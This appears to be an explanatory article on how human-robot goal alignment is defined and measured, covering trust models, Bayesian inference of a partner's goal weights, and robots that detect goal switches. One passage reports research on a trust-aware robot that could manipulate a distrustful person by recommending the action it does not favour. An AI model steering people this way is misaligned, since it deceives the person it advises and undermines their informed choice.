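# Dynamic goal alignment between humans and robots in collaborative tasks: how it is defined and measured

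## What does it mean for a human's and a robot's goals to be aligned during a task?

Dynamic goal alignment is how closely a person's and a robot's goals match, tracked over the course of a shared task. The idea comes from research on human-robot interaction, and it matters most when a task has competing goals. A person who puts safety first and a robot programmed to put speed first may both be working to finish the job, yet repeatedly favour different actions. The gap can narrow as the robot gathers evidence about its partner, or widen when, for instance, the partner's priorities change.

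*M.I.L.E* (2026), an IEEE RO-MAN workshop on human-robot coordination, observes that researchers have traditionally assumed a common goal and a cooperative partner, but that alignment in natural settings is often incomplete, uncertain or changing.

### The search task

The search task in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example. In a video game, 24 students each played a soldier searching a town for gunmen, one building after another. They had 25 minutes to search 40 sites, 23 of which contained threats. A drone scanned each building and reported the chance that a threat was inside. A robot adviser, which the paper simply calls the "robot", then recommended either sending in a robotic armoured vehicle or going in without it. The vehicle kept the soldier from harm but took about 15 seconds to deploy. Going in without it took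 no extra time, but the soldier lost 5 points of health if a gunman was inside.

In the search task, the robot only makes recommendations, and the human decides what to do. In most earlier research on the subject, the robot did the work while a person watched and stepped in if necessary. The search task is therefore more complicated, because the robot's goals affect what happens only to the extent that the person follows its advice.

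The two goals, protecting health and saving time, pull against each other at almost every door. The experimenters told participants to pursue both and left the trade-off to them. To describe how an agent makes that trade-off, Bhat and colleagues use goal weights, numbers that say how much each goal counts for that agent. The two weights sum to 1. They enter a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes:

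R = −(w_health × health loss) − (w_time × time loss)

Both terms are losses, so the highest possible score is zero, and the agent looks for the action with the smallest total loss. The soldier and the robot each have a function of this form, but their weights may differ.

For example, suppose the scan of a building gives a 50% chance of a threat, the soldier's health weight is 0.8, and the robot's is 0.6. In their simulation, Bhat and colleagues set the cost of an injury and the cost of deploying the vehicle at 10 each. With those costs, the expected losses for this building alone are as follows.

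| | Without the vehicle | With the vehicle | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier (health 0.8, time 0.2) | 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Use the vehicle |
| Robot (health 0.6, time 0.4) | 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Go in without it |

Both put health above time, and both have the same information. They still disagree about what to do.

Whether the soldier follows the robot's advice depends on trust, the person's attitude that the robot will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Participants rated their trust on a slider after every site. In the mathematical model behind the task, trust is a number between 0 and 1. It tends to rise after a site where the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative, measured by the person's own reward function, and to fall when it turned out worse. A simulated person with a trust of 0.7 follows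 the advice outright 70% of the time. Otherwise they choose for themselves, usually taking the action with the higher expected reward.

### A definition without a formula

In their study, Bhat and colleagues define value alignment as "the degree of dynamic goal alignment within a task". They give no separate formula for this degree, but in practice they treat alignment as how close the robot's goal weights are to the person's. In the simulation, they paired people and robots with different combinations of health weights and looked at how much trust each pair ended with. In the experiment, they compared robots that kept their own fixed weights with an adaptive robot, which learned the person's weights during the task and acted on them as its own.

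Comparing the partners' weights works well enough with two goals. The weights sum to 1, so one number describes each partner. If a soldier gives one goal a weight of 0.8 and the robot gives it 0.6, the gap between them is 0.2. With four or five goals, researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of weights, and different choices can rank the same human-robot pairs differently.

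Weights describe a trade-off only once the costs they multiply are fixed. If the cost of an injury in the example rises from 10 to 20, the robot, with its weight still at 0.6, expects to lose 6 without the vehicle and 4 with it, so its recommendation flips. Two partners with identical weights may thus want different things if they disagree about how bad an injury is compared with a delay. Similarity of weights is a fair stand-in for similarity of goals when both partners use the same scale of costs. They do so by construction in the simulation, but a robot working with a real soldier is not given the soldier's scale.

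### Values, goals and preferences

Bhat and colleagues often write "values/goals", as though the two words were interchangeable, and many other researchers do the same. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles and found that researchers used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the thing to align. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) needed a firm definition before they could build a questionnaire on perceived alignment. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, they cite another review of 94 papers, which found that 79% did not explain what values are and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them.

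Both teams distinguish values, goals and preferences in much the same way. A value, the most general of the three, is a desirable end state or way of behaving that guides a person across situations. A goal is a concrete end state that a person pursues within a particular task to serve one or more values. A preference ranks options or outcomes based on those goals and values. For a soldier, concern for human life is a value, getting through the town unhurt is a goal, and sending the vehicle into a particular building rather than walking in is a preference.

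Goal weights fall somewhere between the last two. McKinlay and colleagues count priorities between goals as preferences, so a health weight of 0.8 is, strictly speaking, a preference for one goal over another. The reward function contains no values in their sense. Bhat and colleagues measure agreement about goals and their relative importance. They call this value alignment, but "goal alignment" is more accurate.

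The difference matters in practice because a system cannot always infer the values behind a goal from the goal itself. Hegemann and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that answers someone's mail while they are away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The user values consistency and has refused such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal and cites the user's rules. The user would have granted the extension because, in a case this serious, they put care for the student above the rule. The assistant did not know the values behind the earlier refusals.

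Something similar could happen in the search task. Two soldiers might both weight health at 0.8, one because he fears being shot and the other because she wants to be fit to help civilians later in the day. As long as every building presents the same choice, the robot cannot tell the soldiers apart and doesn't need to. But if a civilian in the next building is bleeding and a 15-second delay may be fatal, the second soldier may want to run in immediately. A robot that has copied the number 0.8 will still give both soldiers the same advice.

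There is a reasonable case for aligning only goals, not values. A robot can estimate a weight from a few dozen choices, but values are much harder to infer. McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples, and they cite research by Liscio and colleagues suggesting that behaviour alone may not reveal enough about them. For a bounded task in stable circumstances, the weights may be all the robot needs. Problems arise in situations that the earlier choices did not cover, which the robot cannot recognise from the weights alone.

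### Two senses of "dynamic"

Alignment can change during a task either because the robot's estimate of its partner improves or because the goals themselves change. Researchers call both "dynamic", though they are quite different problems.

In the search task, alignment is "dynamic" because the robot's estimate of the person's health weight changes. The robot starts with a prior, a spread of probability over the health weights the person might have, and revises it after each choice the person makes. In the model, the person's own weight stays constant for the whole mission. If an adaptive robot begins with a health weight of 0.5 and moves towards a soldier's weight of 0.8, alignment rises even though the soldier has not changed.

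Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, study people whose goals actually change partway through a task. In their example, a mason lays bricks on a noisy building site while a robot mixes cement and fetches sand and water. A rainstorm stops the outdoor work, and the crew moves inside to put up drywall panels. The mason can't explain the change aloud because of the machinery and ear protection, so the robot can learn of it only by observing that the mason now reaches for drywall screws. More mortar would now hinder the work, but the water already delivered can still be used to rinse tools. Ghose and colleagues note that most earlier research on inferring human goals assumed that a person's intent stays the same throughout the collaboration.

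The word "goal" also means slightly different things in these two examples. For Ghose and colleagues, a goal is a particular result, such as a finished wall or one of 30 recipes in their cooking experiments, and a person pursues one at a time. The soldier in the search task pursues both goals at once, and only the balance between them could change. Such a goal switch might follow a radio message that the team has five minutes to leave town. The soldier would still care about injury but would give more weight to time.

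The robot needs to treat old evidence differently under the two senses. When the person's goals are fixed, every past choice is useful evidence, so a longer record is better. Once the person switches goals, part of the record reflects goals they no longer have.

Goals change at different speeds depending on the cause. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish changes of context, which can happen between one decision and the next, from slower changes in the people a system serves, and from changes in a society's values over years or centuries. Their example of the fastest kind is a care robot that has to treat a patient and a care professional differently, and may have to adjust in the time it takes to move between their rooms. Normally, only the faster changes happen within a single task. A machine partner's goals can also drift. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026)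 discuss software agents built on large language models. They point out that updates, new instructions from the operator and accumulated memory can all alter such an agent's objectives from one session to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The search-task robot is far simpler, but a robot that runs on such a model would have the same problem.

### Whose goals are the standard?

A gap between two sets of weights may mean that the robot has made a mistake, or only that the partners differ. The interpretation depends on a decision the researchers make before they measure anything.

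*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) treats the human's priorities as the correct ones. In its game, a human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The team has four goals: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect resources. Before play, the experimenters gave only the commander a weight for each goal, with the four weights summing to 1. The scouts propose moves, the commander accepts or rejects them, and the scouts have to infer the weights from these answers. If time matters more than resources, for example, they should leave some of the gold behind. Any remaining difference between the scouts' estimate and the commander's weights counts as the robots' error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which a person and a robot work for a reward that only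 the person knows, also assumes that the human's priorities are correct.

Bhat and colleagues state that in their task "there is no true reward function". The designers set the robot's initial weights, participants bring their own, and neither set is by definition correct. The researchers add that, from the team's point of view, nobody knows whether the person's values are the best ones for the job. The gap is therefore a difference between the person's weights and the robot's, and whether anyone should close it is an open question.

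Yuan and colleagues assigned the weights, so they could check the scouts' estimates against a known answer. This makes the task somewhat artificial, because the commander is acting on priorities read off a screen. In the search task, the priorities are the participants' own, but the experimenters can judge them only from the participants' ratings and choices.

The search task is also not completely neutral between the human's and the robot's goals. Bhat and colleagues scored team performance by combining remaining health and remaining time according to the preference each participant had stated before the mission. Their trust model also uses the human's reward function to evaluate each recommendation. So although neither partner's weights are correct by definition, the team is evaluated mostly by the human's. A robot that delivered a slower and safer mission than its partner wanted could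 score badly, even if a commanding officer might approve of the result.

The case of that officer shows why the choice of standard matters. McKinlay and colleagues observe that an autonomous agent almost always acts as a proxy for a person or group, and they argue that alignment should not mean subsuming one partner's values under another's. A robot's "own" weights may be arbitrary settings, but they may also reflect the priorities of an employer, a regulator or the other people whom the task affects.

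### Trust, shared understanding and timing

A team can have aligned goals and lack other things that teamwork needs, and it can have those other things without aligned goals.

Trust is the easiest concept to confuse with alignment because the two often occur together. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, each occurred without the other. When threats were rare, simulated people kept a high level of trust in robots whose weights differed from their own. In another set of runs, the human and the robot had matching weights because both were extremely averse to risk, yet trust was generally very low. The robot chose the action with the best expected reward, which often meant taking the vehicle. The simulated human judged the advice by actual outcomes, so it seemed overcautious after a string of empty buildings.

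Shared mental models are different from aligned goals. Lou and colleagues describe a mental model as a structured representation of the task, the roles, the equipment and what might go wrong. When teammates' models are similar enough, they can anticipate one another with little need to talk. These models concern how things are and what will happen next, whereas goal weights concern what matters. In the search task, as described by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) in a companion paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot has advance information about the threat at each site that the human lacks, so the two can disagree even when their goals match. Suppose both partners weight health at 0.8, but the robot puts the chance of a gunman at 60% and the soldier puts it at 10%. Under the simulation's costs, the robot favours the vehicle and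 the soldier favours walking in. Better information would resolve their disagreement. In the table above, the partners agreed on a 50% threat but disagreed on the weights, so more scanning would not have resolved theirs.

Partners who share a goal can still work together poorly if they act at different speeds. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez paired people with a software agent in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work together to make and deliver onion soup under time pressure. When the agent acted at its native speed of one action per frame, the mixed teams delivered only 13% as much as the better of the all-human and all-AI teams. When the researchers slowed the agent to a human pace and changed nothing else about it, the figure rose to 75%. Some of that rise occurred because the all-AI teams used for comparison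 also slowed down. But the people and the agent also divided the chores more clearly, with the agent handling more of the onions and the people more of the plating.

Hegemann and colleagues describe how a user may trust an agent, work well with it and share its understanding of the task, even though the agent pursues outcomes the user would not endorse.

### A broader use of the word

Some researchers include several of these things in alignment itself. In "Human-robot teams depend on alignment", an article in *Nature Electronics*, Dana Kulić of Monash University and her co-authors define alignment as a shared and current understanding of what each teammate can and cannot do, of the task and the situation, and of who does what and when. The article has been summarised by CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency and a partner in the work. A team has to keep renewing that understanding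 because a robot's abilities vary with its surroundings and people differ in expertise and priorities. More communication does not automatically help, since the wrong message at the wrong moment adds to a teammate's workload.

Kulić and colleagues agree with Bhat and colleagues that alignment changes during a task, but they differ on what has to match. Under Kulić's broader definition, a robot may need to consider human priorities, but it can do so without sharing them. The soldier and the robot in the table could each have perfect information about the other's weights and still have different priorities. Conversely, a robot with exactly the soldier's weights would be misaligned in Kulić's sense if it kept recommending a vehicle that had broken down, or if its advice arrived after the soldier had gone through the door.

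## How does a robot learn its partner's goals as they work?

In the search task, the robot works out the soldier's health weight from the soldier's decisions. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward function to find good actions. Bhat and colleagues use a Bayesian version, in which the robot revises its prior after every building.

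Inferring someone's goals is harder for a robot that advises them than for an observer watching them work alone. A soldier who follows the robot's recommendation may agree with it or may simply be deferring to the robot. To distinguish the two even roughly, the robot needs to estimate how much the soldier trusts it, so the method tracks trust as well as goals.

### Trust as the state of the mission

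Bhat and colleagues describe the mission as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Here the agent is the robot, each step is a building, and the actions are the robot's two possible recommendations. The state is the soldier's trust, because trust carries over from one building to the next and affects whether the soldier will follow the next recommendation. The robot picks the recommendation with the highest value of:

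expected reward at this building + γ × expected value of the resulting trust

The discount factor γ sets how much later buildings count. The robot finds these values by working backwards from the last building, where only the immediate reward counts because no advice remains. It uses the value of each trust level there to calculate the values for the building before, and so on back to the first. A robot that plans this way may give up a little reward at one building so that the soldier will listen at the next.

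Such planning can also encourage manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) considers people who do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. A robot could steer such a person by recommending the action it doesn't favour, so it would have little reason to earn trust. Researchers had dealt with this by adding an extra reward for gaining trust. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues instead assume that a distrustful person ignores the advice and decides independently. They report that this assumption removes both the problem and the need for the extra reward, as long as the robot's values match the person's. Two of the three robots in their experiment kept their own weights, so their values may not have matched the person's.

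### How trust rises and falls

The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a spread of probability between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its average serves as the prediction:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

After a success the robot adds a fixed amount to α, and after a failure it adds a different amount to β. These amounts and the starting values vary from person to person, and the robot estimates them from the person's trust ratings.

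Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, chose this form because it reproduces earlier experimental findings that trust depends heavily on its previous level, usually changes more after failures than after successes, and stabilizes with experience. In one of their illustrations, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. If both start at 50, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.58, while one failure lowers it to 0.33. With these step sizes, trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time eventually settles at about 0.62.

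Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones, and its typical prediction error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. The model fit less well for participants they called "oscillators" and "disbelievers", who did not revise their trust in the steady way it assumes.

Those drones succeeded when they detected a threat correctly, but in the search task, success depends on the person's goals. The Michigan group introduced this test in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022). Suppose the robot recommends using the vehicle and the site being searched contains a gunman. With both costs at 10, a soldier with a health weight of 0.8 loses 2 by using the vehicle and would have lost 8 without it, so the advice was a success. For a soldier with a health weight of 0.3, the losses are 7 and 3, so the same advice was a failure.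 The robot's estimates of the soldier's trust and weights therefore depend on each other.

### From a decision to a belief about goals

The soldier follows the advice outright with a probability equal to their trust, t. When they choose independently instead, the probability that they pick the vehicle is:

q = e^(κ × reward with vehicle) / [e^(κ × reward with vehicle) + e^(κ × reward without)]

When the rationality coefficient κ is 0, the soldier chooses at random. As κ increases, the soldier takes the better action more reliably. Bhat and colleagues set κ to 1 in their simulation.

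After each decision, the robot takes every candidate health weight w and multiplies its old probability by the chance that a soldier with that weight would have acted as this one did. Let p(w) be the chance that such a soldier, choosing independently, would pick the recommended action. The rules are then:

- If the soldier accepts the advice: new belief in w ∝ [t + (1 − t) × p(w)] × old belief in w
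- If the soldier overrides it: new belief in w ∝ (1 − t) × [1 − p(w)] × old belief in w

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The robot rescales the results to sum to 1 and uses the average of the distribution as its estimate of the soldier's health weight.

For example, suppose the robot considers only two health weights, 0.3 and 0.8, and initially assigns them equal probability. The chance of a threat is 70%, both costs are 10, κ is 1 and trust is 0.5. The soldier uses the vehicle.

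| | Health weight 0.3 | Health weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the vehicle | 0.3 × 10 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 0.8 × 10 × 0.7 = 5.6 |
| Expected loss with the vehicle | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Chance of choosing the vehicle independently | 0.007 | 0.973 |
| Chance of using it against advice | 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.004 | 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.487 |
| Chance of using it on advice | 0.5 + 0.004 = 0.504 | 0.5 + 0.487 = 0.987 |

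If the robot had recommended going in without the vehicle, its belief in the weight of 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.004), or about 0.99. If it had recommended the vehicle, the belief rises only to 0.987 / (0.987 + 0.504), or about 0.66. The soldier used the vehicle in both cases, but the belief rises less in the second because a soldier who cared little about health could easily have used the vehicle just because the robot recommended it.

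### A trusting partner reveals less

At a trust of 0.9, the robot learns almost nothing when a soldier accepts its advice. A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 would accept the vehicle 99.7% of the time and one with a weight of 0.3 would accept it 90.1% of the time, so the robot's belief that the weight is 0.8 rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. The robot still learns as much from an override as it does at lower trust, because the factor (1 − t) is the same for both candidate weights and cancels out, but overrides become rare. A soldier with a weight of 0.8 would reject advice to go in unprotected about 49% of the time at a trust of 0.5, and about 10% of the time at 0.9.

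If trust stayed at 0.9 and every building looked like this one, the robot would need 48 accepted recommendations to learn as much as it does from one override, but a mission has only 40 buildings. If trust stayed at 0.5, the robot would need eight.

People often defer to a machine's advice. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants identified animals, and some of the participants saw recommendations from a machine-learning system. Those who saw the recommendations gave the same answer as the system 84.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% for those who didn't. A robot that treated every accepted suggestion as a sign of shared goals would therefore badly overestimate how well it knew its partner's goals.

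As an adaptive robot's advice improves, the person trusts it more and overrides it less, so the robot learns more slowly. This does little harm if its estimate of the person's goals is already good. But if the person trusts the robot highly from the start, perhaps because of its good reputation, the robot may finish the mission with an estimate close to its prior.

### Three robots

Bhat and colleagues compared three robots that differ in how they use the estimated weights. Each robot attributes weights to the person, which it uses to judge whether its advice succeeded, update its estimate of trust and predict what the person will do. It also needs its own weights for choosing what to recommend.

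| Robot | Weights it attributes to the person | Weights it uses to choose advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Its own | Its own |
| Non-adaptive learner | Learned from the person | Its own |
| Adaptive robot | Learned from the person | Learned from the person |

The non-adaptive learner is the useful control because it learns its partner's goals without adopting them. Its advice can differ from the non-learner's, even though both pursue the same goal weights, because each plans around what it expects the person to do, and the non-adaptive learner should predict this more accurately.

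Every participant completed one mission with each robot, in a varied order and without being told which was which. Bhat and colleagues' companion paper reports two versions of the experiment. For 30 participants, the robot began with an informed prior that favoured protecting health. The researchers built this prior by running the same learning method on data from earlier participants at the same university. For the other 24, the robot began with an uninformed prior, under which every weight was equally likely.

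In the uninformed version, the two robots that did not adapt also took their fixed weights from the uniform prior, which suggests a health weight of 0.5. With the simulation's equal costs, such a robot's expected loss is 5 with the vehicle and less than 5 without it, unless a threat is certain. If it considered one building at a time, it would therefore always favour going in unprotected. If the costs in the experiment were similar, the adaptive robot was compared with robots that gave rather reckless advice.

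### When people choose differently from the model

The robot's belief of 0.99 in the example depends on the assumption that a person who rejects advice then acts on their own goals. If the soldier instead does the opposite of whatever a distrusted robot says, the override is equally likely under both health weights, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.50.

The result also depends on the rationality coefficient, κ. With κ at 0.1 instead of 1, the same override raises the belief in 0.8 only to 0.61, because such an erratic soldier might have used the vehicle by chance. The robot cannot easily find the right κ from choices alone, because doubling κ has exactly the same effect on the predicted choices as doubling both costs. The same choices could come from a careful person with mild concerns or a careless person with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023)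 notes that estimating the coefficient requires a calibration reward function, which means the researcher needs some cases in which they already know what the person wants.

The damage done by a wrong model depends on how wrong it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and found that wrongly treating them as merely noisy did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a nearby reward because they haven't considered a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they weighed both would conclude that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) had more encouraging results. In its simulations of biased people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards when certain conditions on the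 model were likely to hold. The search-task model would probably still work if κ were slightly off. A soldier who thinks the drone overstates the danger is a bigger problem, because they would walk into buildings that the scan marks as dangerous and the robot would infer a low health weight.

The update also weights the first building as heavily as the fortieth, which is right only if the person's goals and way of choosing stay the same. Switching goals breaks this assumption, and so does learning through practice. A participant may need several buildings to learn what a 70% threat reading means, and the robot will treat their early mistakes as evidence about their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed a fixed way of acting, and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning.

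Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that having two goals and two actions simplifies the problem. With more actions, the choice model needs only a longer sum, but the trust model is harder to extend because it compares each recommendation with the only alternative. With five options, it is unclear whether a recommendation should count as a failure whenever another option would have been slightly better. Adding goals increases the computation. If the robot tracks weights in steps of 0.01, there are 101 possible combinations for two goals and 176,851 for four.

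### More goals than a person can attend to

When a task has several goals, people do not attend to them all equally. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee. Its four goals are to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, keep away from a laptop, and keep away from a person. A demonstrator who concentrates on not spilling may pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from this whether the demonstrator doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

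Merker and colleagues model the problem by giving each goal its own rationality coefficient. A goal's weight affects behaviour only when multiplied by this coefficient, so if the product is zero, either number could be zero. Their robot looks for goals on which the demonstrations vary widely, uses a language model to discard those that seem irrelevant to the task, and then tells the person what it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. The person then gives new demonstrations with that goal in mind.

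In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these explanations improved the learned reward function by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores among the test movements. Further demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018. The effect is small, and the explanations in the study always named the right goal, whereas a robot relying on its own diagnosis would sometimes name the wrong one.

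Demonstrations are tiring, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, let the robot ask which of two movements the person prefers. The robot revises its prior by keeping what it has learned about the well-demonstrated goals, starting over on the neglected ones, and assuming that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its questions then focus on the neglected goals. In simulation, this recovered 13% more reward after five questions than the standard method. In a study with 12 people, the revised prior and a verbal cue about what to focus on each helped, and combining them helped more.

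When only one goal had been neglected, however, the simulated robot's performance peaked after a few cued questions and then declined. The robot could learn from the answers what the person wanted for that goal in isolation, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named goal over the rest. A robot that asks about one goal at a time can therefore fail to learn the goal weights, which describe this balance.

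### Goals stated in language

People can also say what matters to them. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues' *QuickLAP* (2025), a person corrects a semi-autonomous car with the steering wheel while speaking. Steering away from a traffic cone may also take the car out of its lane and into a puddle, so the movement alone could reflect any of up to six goals. If the driver says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which goals the remark concerns, how far their weights should shift, and how clear the remark was. The car combines these estimates with the steering correction, relying more on the steering when the words are vague.

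In simulated driving, the combined method had a lower error after one correction than learning from steering alone had after four. It also produced the most accurate weights in a study with 15 non-expert drivers, who often gave indirect instructions such as "move to the right lane". The unoptimised system took roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark, which is a long time on a real road. *Masked IRL* (2025) also combines language with behaviour, but trains a single model on demonstrations labelled with commands so that the model can serve users with different preferences.

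Both methods need a list of possible goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement for a robot that helps someone cook in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. If the cook asks for "something sweet and healthy" and fetches oats, a language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the action. The robot asks a question only when its uncertainty outweighs the burden of interrupting, which is greatest just after the previous question. Over 967 simulated meals, its best guess was correct at 57.5% of steps when it asked no questions and at 75% to 79% when it asked about two per meal on average.

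A robot can also gather evidence through its own actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) notes that most methods wait for the human to act and then interpret the result. Its robot looks for points at which the possible recipes call for different next steps, and it identified the cook's goal earlier than two existing methods. An adviser in the search task could similarly pay attention to the buildings where soldiers with different health weights would make different choices.

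The open-ended approach is still slow. In three trials with a physical robot, Ghose and colleagues' system took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step. In their tests, they also assumed that the cook wanted the same dish from start to finish.

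## What happens when the partner's goals change partway through?

When a person changes goals mid-task, a robot that assumes goals are fixed keeps counting the evidence for the old goal. The more of that evidence it has gathered, the longer it takes to detect the change.

### Fixed-goal and switching-goal learners

Suppose a cook is making either a salad or a stew, and the robot starts with even odds. Each of the cook's actions is three times as likely under the true goal as under the other. After ten actions towards a salad, the odds in favour of salad are 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1. The cook then switches to stew. Each new action divides the odds by three, so the robot needs to see ten more actions to return to even odds. If the cook had switched after 20 actions, the robot would need to see 20 more.

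A switching-goal learner adds one step to the calculation. Before each action, it allows for a small chance that the cook has just changed goals. If that chance is 5%, then:

belief in salad before the next action = 0.95 × old belief in salad + 0.05 × old belief in stew

It then updates on the action as usual. After the same ten salad actions, the two learners respond to the switch as follows.

| Actions since the switch | Belief in stew, fixed-goal learner | Belief in stew, switching-goal learner |
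|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

The switching-goal learner favours stew at the third action. In exchange, it is less certain while the goal is stable. Its belief in salad levels off at about 97%, however many salad actions it observes, while the fixed-goal learner reaches 99.998% after ten. It is also easier to mislead. If the cook still wants a salad but takes one action that looks more like making stew, its belief in salad drops from 97% to 81%. Three such actions in a row would make it favour stew.

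The size of this effect depends on the assumed chance of a switch. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, set it at 10% per step, and Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*, set it at 20%. In the salad example, a learner that assumes 20% never gives any goal a probability above 89%, and a single contrary action is enough to change which goal it ranks as most likely. Even 5% is high for a cook, since it implies an average of 1.4 switches over 28 actions. The transition matrix in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) also allows a different probability for each pair of goals.

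The search-task robot learns as if the soldier's goal were fixed. If the soldier's priorities changed after the 20th building, and every choice were equally informative, the robot would return to even odds between the old and new priorities only at the 40th building, when the mission ends. To follow such a change, it would have to shift a little of its belief back to the other health weights before each building.

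### Switching-goal learners in practice

Jain and Argall tested their method with 12 novices, who used a joystick to move a robot arm towards one of several objects. In one extra trial per task, participants changed their target midway. They compared their method with one based only on the arm's current distance from each object and one based on its whole path. The whole-path method identified goals soonest, but after a change it often assigned high confidence to the wrong one. The current-distance method usually identified the target only near the end of the movement.

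In trials where the goal changed, the better of two versions of the switching-goal learner assigned significantly more probability to the right target than the whole-path method did. It was not correct significantly more of the time, so its main advantage was avoiding confident errors. Such errors matter because the robot also helped steer the arm, and Jain and Argall note that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than none. Their robot helped only when its top guess led the second by more than 30 percentage points.

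*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found a similar benefit in a version of the Overcooked cooking game. Its software cook sorts partners into types by how they play and tracks which type it is facing. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced its partner with another software agent that had different preferences. A version of the cook that did not allow for switches did not update its estimate of the partner's type and earned less in the second half.

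These methods discount all old evidence at the same rate, but some of it stays relevant when the goal changes. A cook who switches from salad to stew can still use the chopped vegetables. Ghose and colleagues argue that methods like Jain and Argall's cannot identify which earlier actions still matter.

### A robot that notices a change of recipe

In *I've Changed My Mind*, by Ghose and colleagues, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits. The person doesn't name the recipe and may switch to another partway through. The robot has a list of all the recipes and a "policy bank", a large collection of action sequences for completing each recipe.

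The robot tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. As long as at least one subset still fits a recipe in the bank, the robot assumes the goal is the same. If none fits, it infers that the person has switched goals.

Suppose the cook has fetched berries and switched on the blender for a smoothie, but then puts yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. If these actions no longer fit a single recipe, the robot ranks the earlier ones by how common they are across the recipes and discards the rarest first, until the remaining actions and the new one fit a recipe. Fetching berries is useful for several dishes, so it is more likely to be kept than switching on the blender.

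The robot then looks three actions ahead from each surviving subset and prefers steps that would help with many of the remaining recipes, since these are probably useful whichever one the cook has chosen. Doing these steps also makes it easier to infer the recipe from the cook's next action. Neither partner may repeat an action, so once the robot has done the shared steps, the cook is left mostly with distinctive ones, which Ghose and colleagues call "differentiating actions". For example, if the robot has already fetched the fruit and yogurt, the cook soon has to either blend them or layer them in a glass.

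A robot can miss a change of recipe while the old and new recipes share steps. If the cook is chopping vegetables for a salad and decides to make a stew instead, the robot can't tell from the chopping. This delay in noticing does little harm, because help with the vegetables is useful for both dishes.

### How well did it recover?

In simulation, any of the 30 recipes could come first and any of the other 29 second, which gives 870 combinations. Ghose and colleagues ran each combination three times, with three kinds of simulated cook. The first never changed recipe. The second switched once, at a random point, and made no mistakes. The third also switched once but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step.

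They compared their robot with an adapted version of Jain and Argall's switching-goal learner and with two methods that assume a fixed goal. The first fixed-goal method, Critical Decision Points, guides the cook towards moments when different recipes call for different next steps. The second, Information Gain Maximization, chooses the robot actions that should reveal the most about the recipe, whether or not they help to make it.

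Three of their measures describe how well a robot follows its partner's goal:

- **First correct guess after the switch:** the number of steps until the robot first names the new goal.
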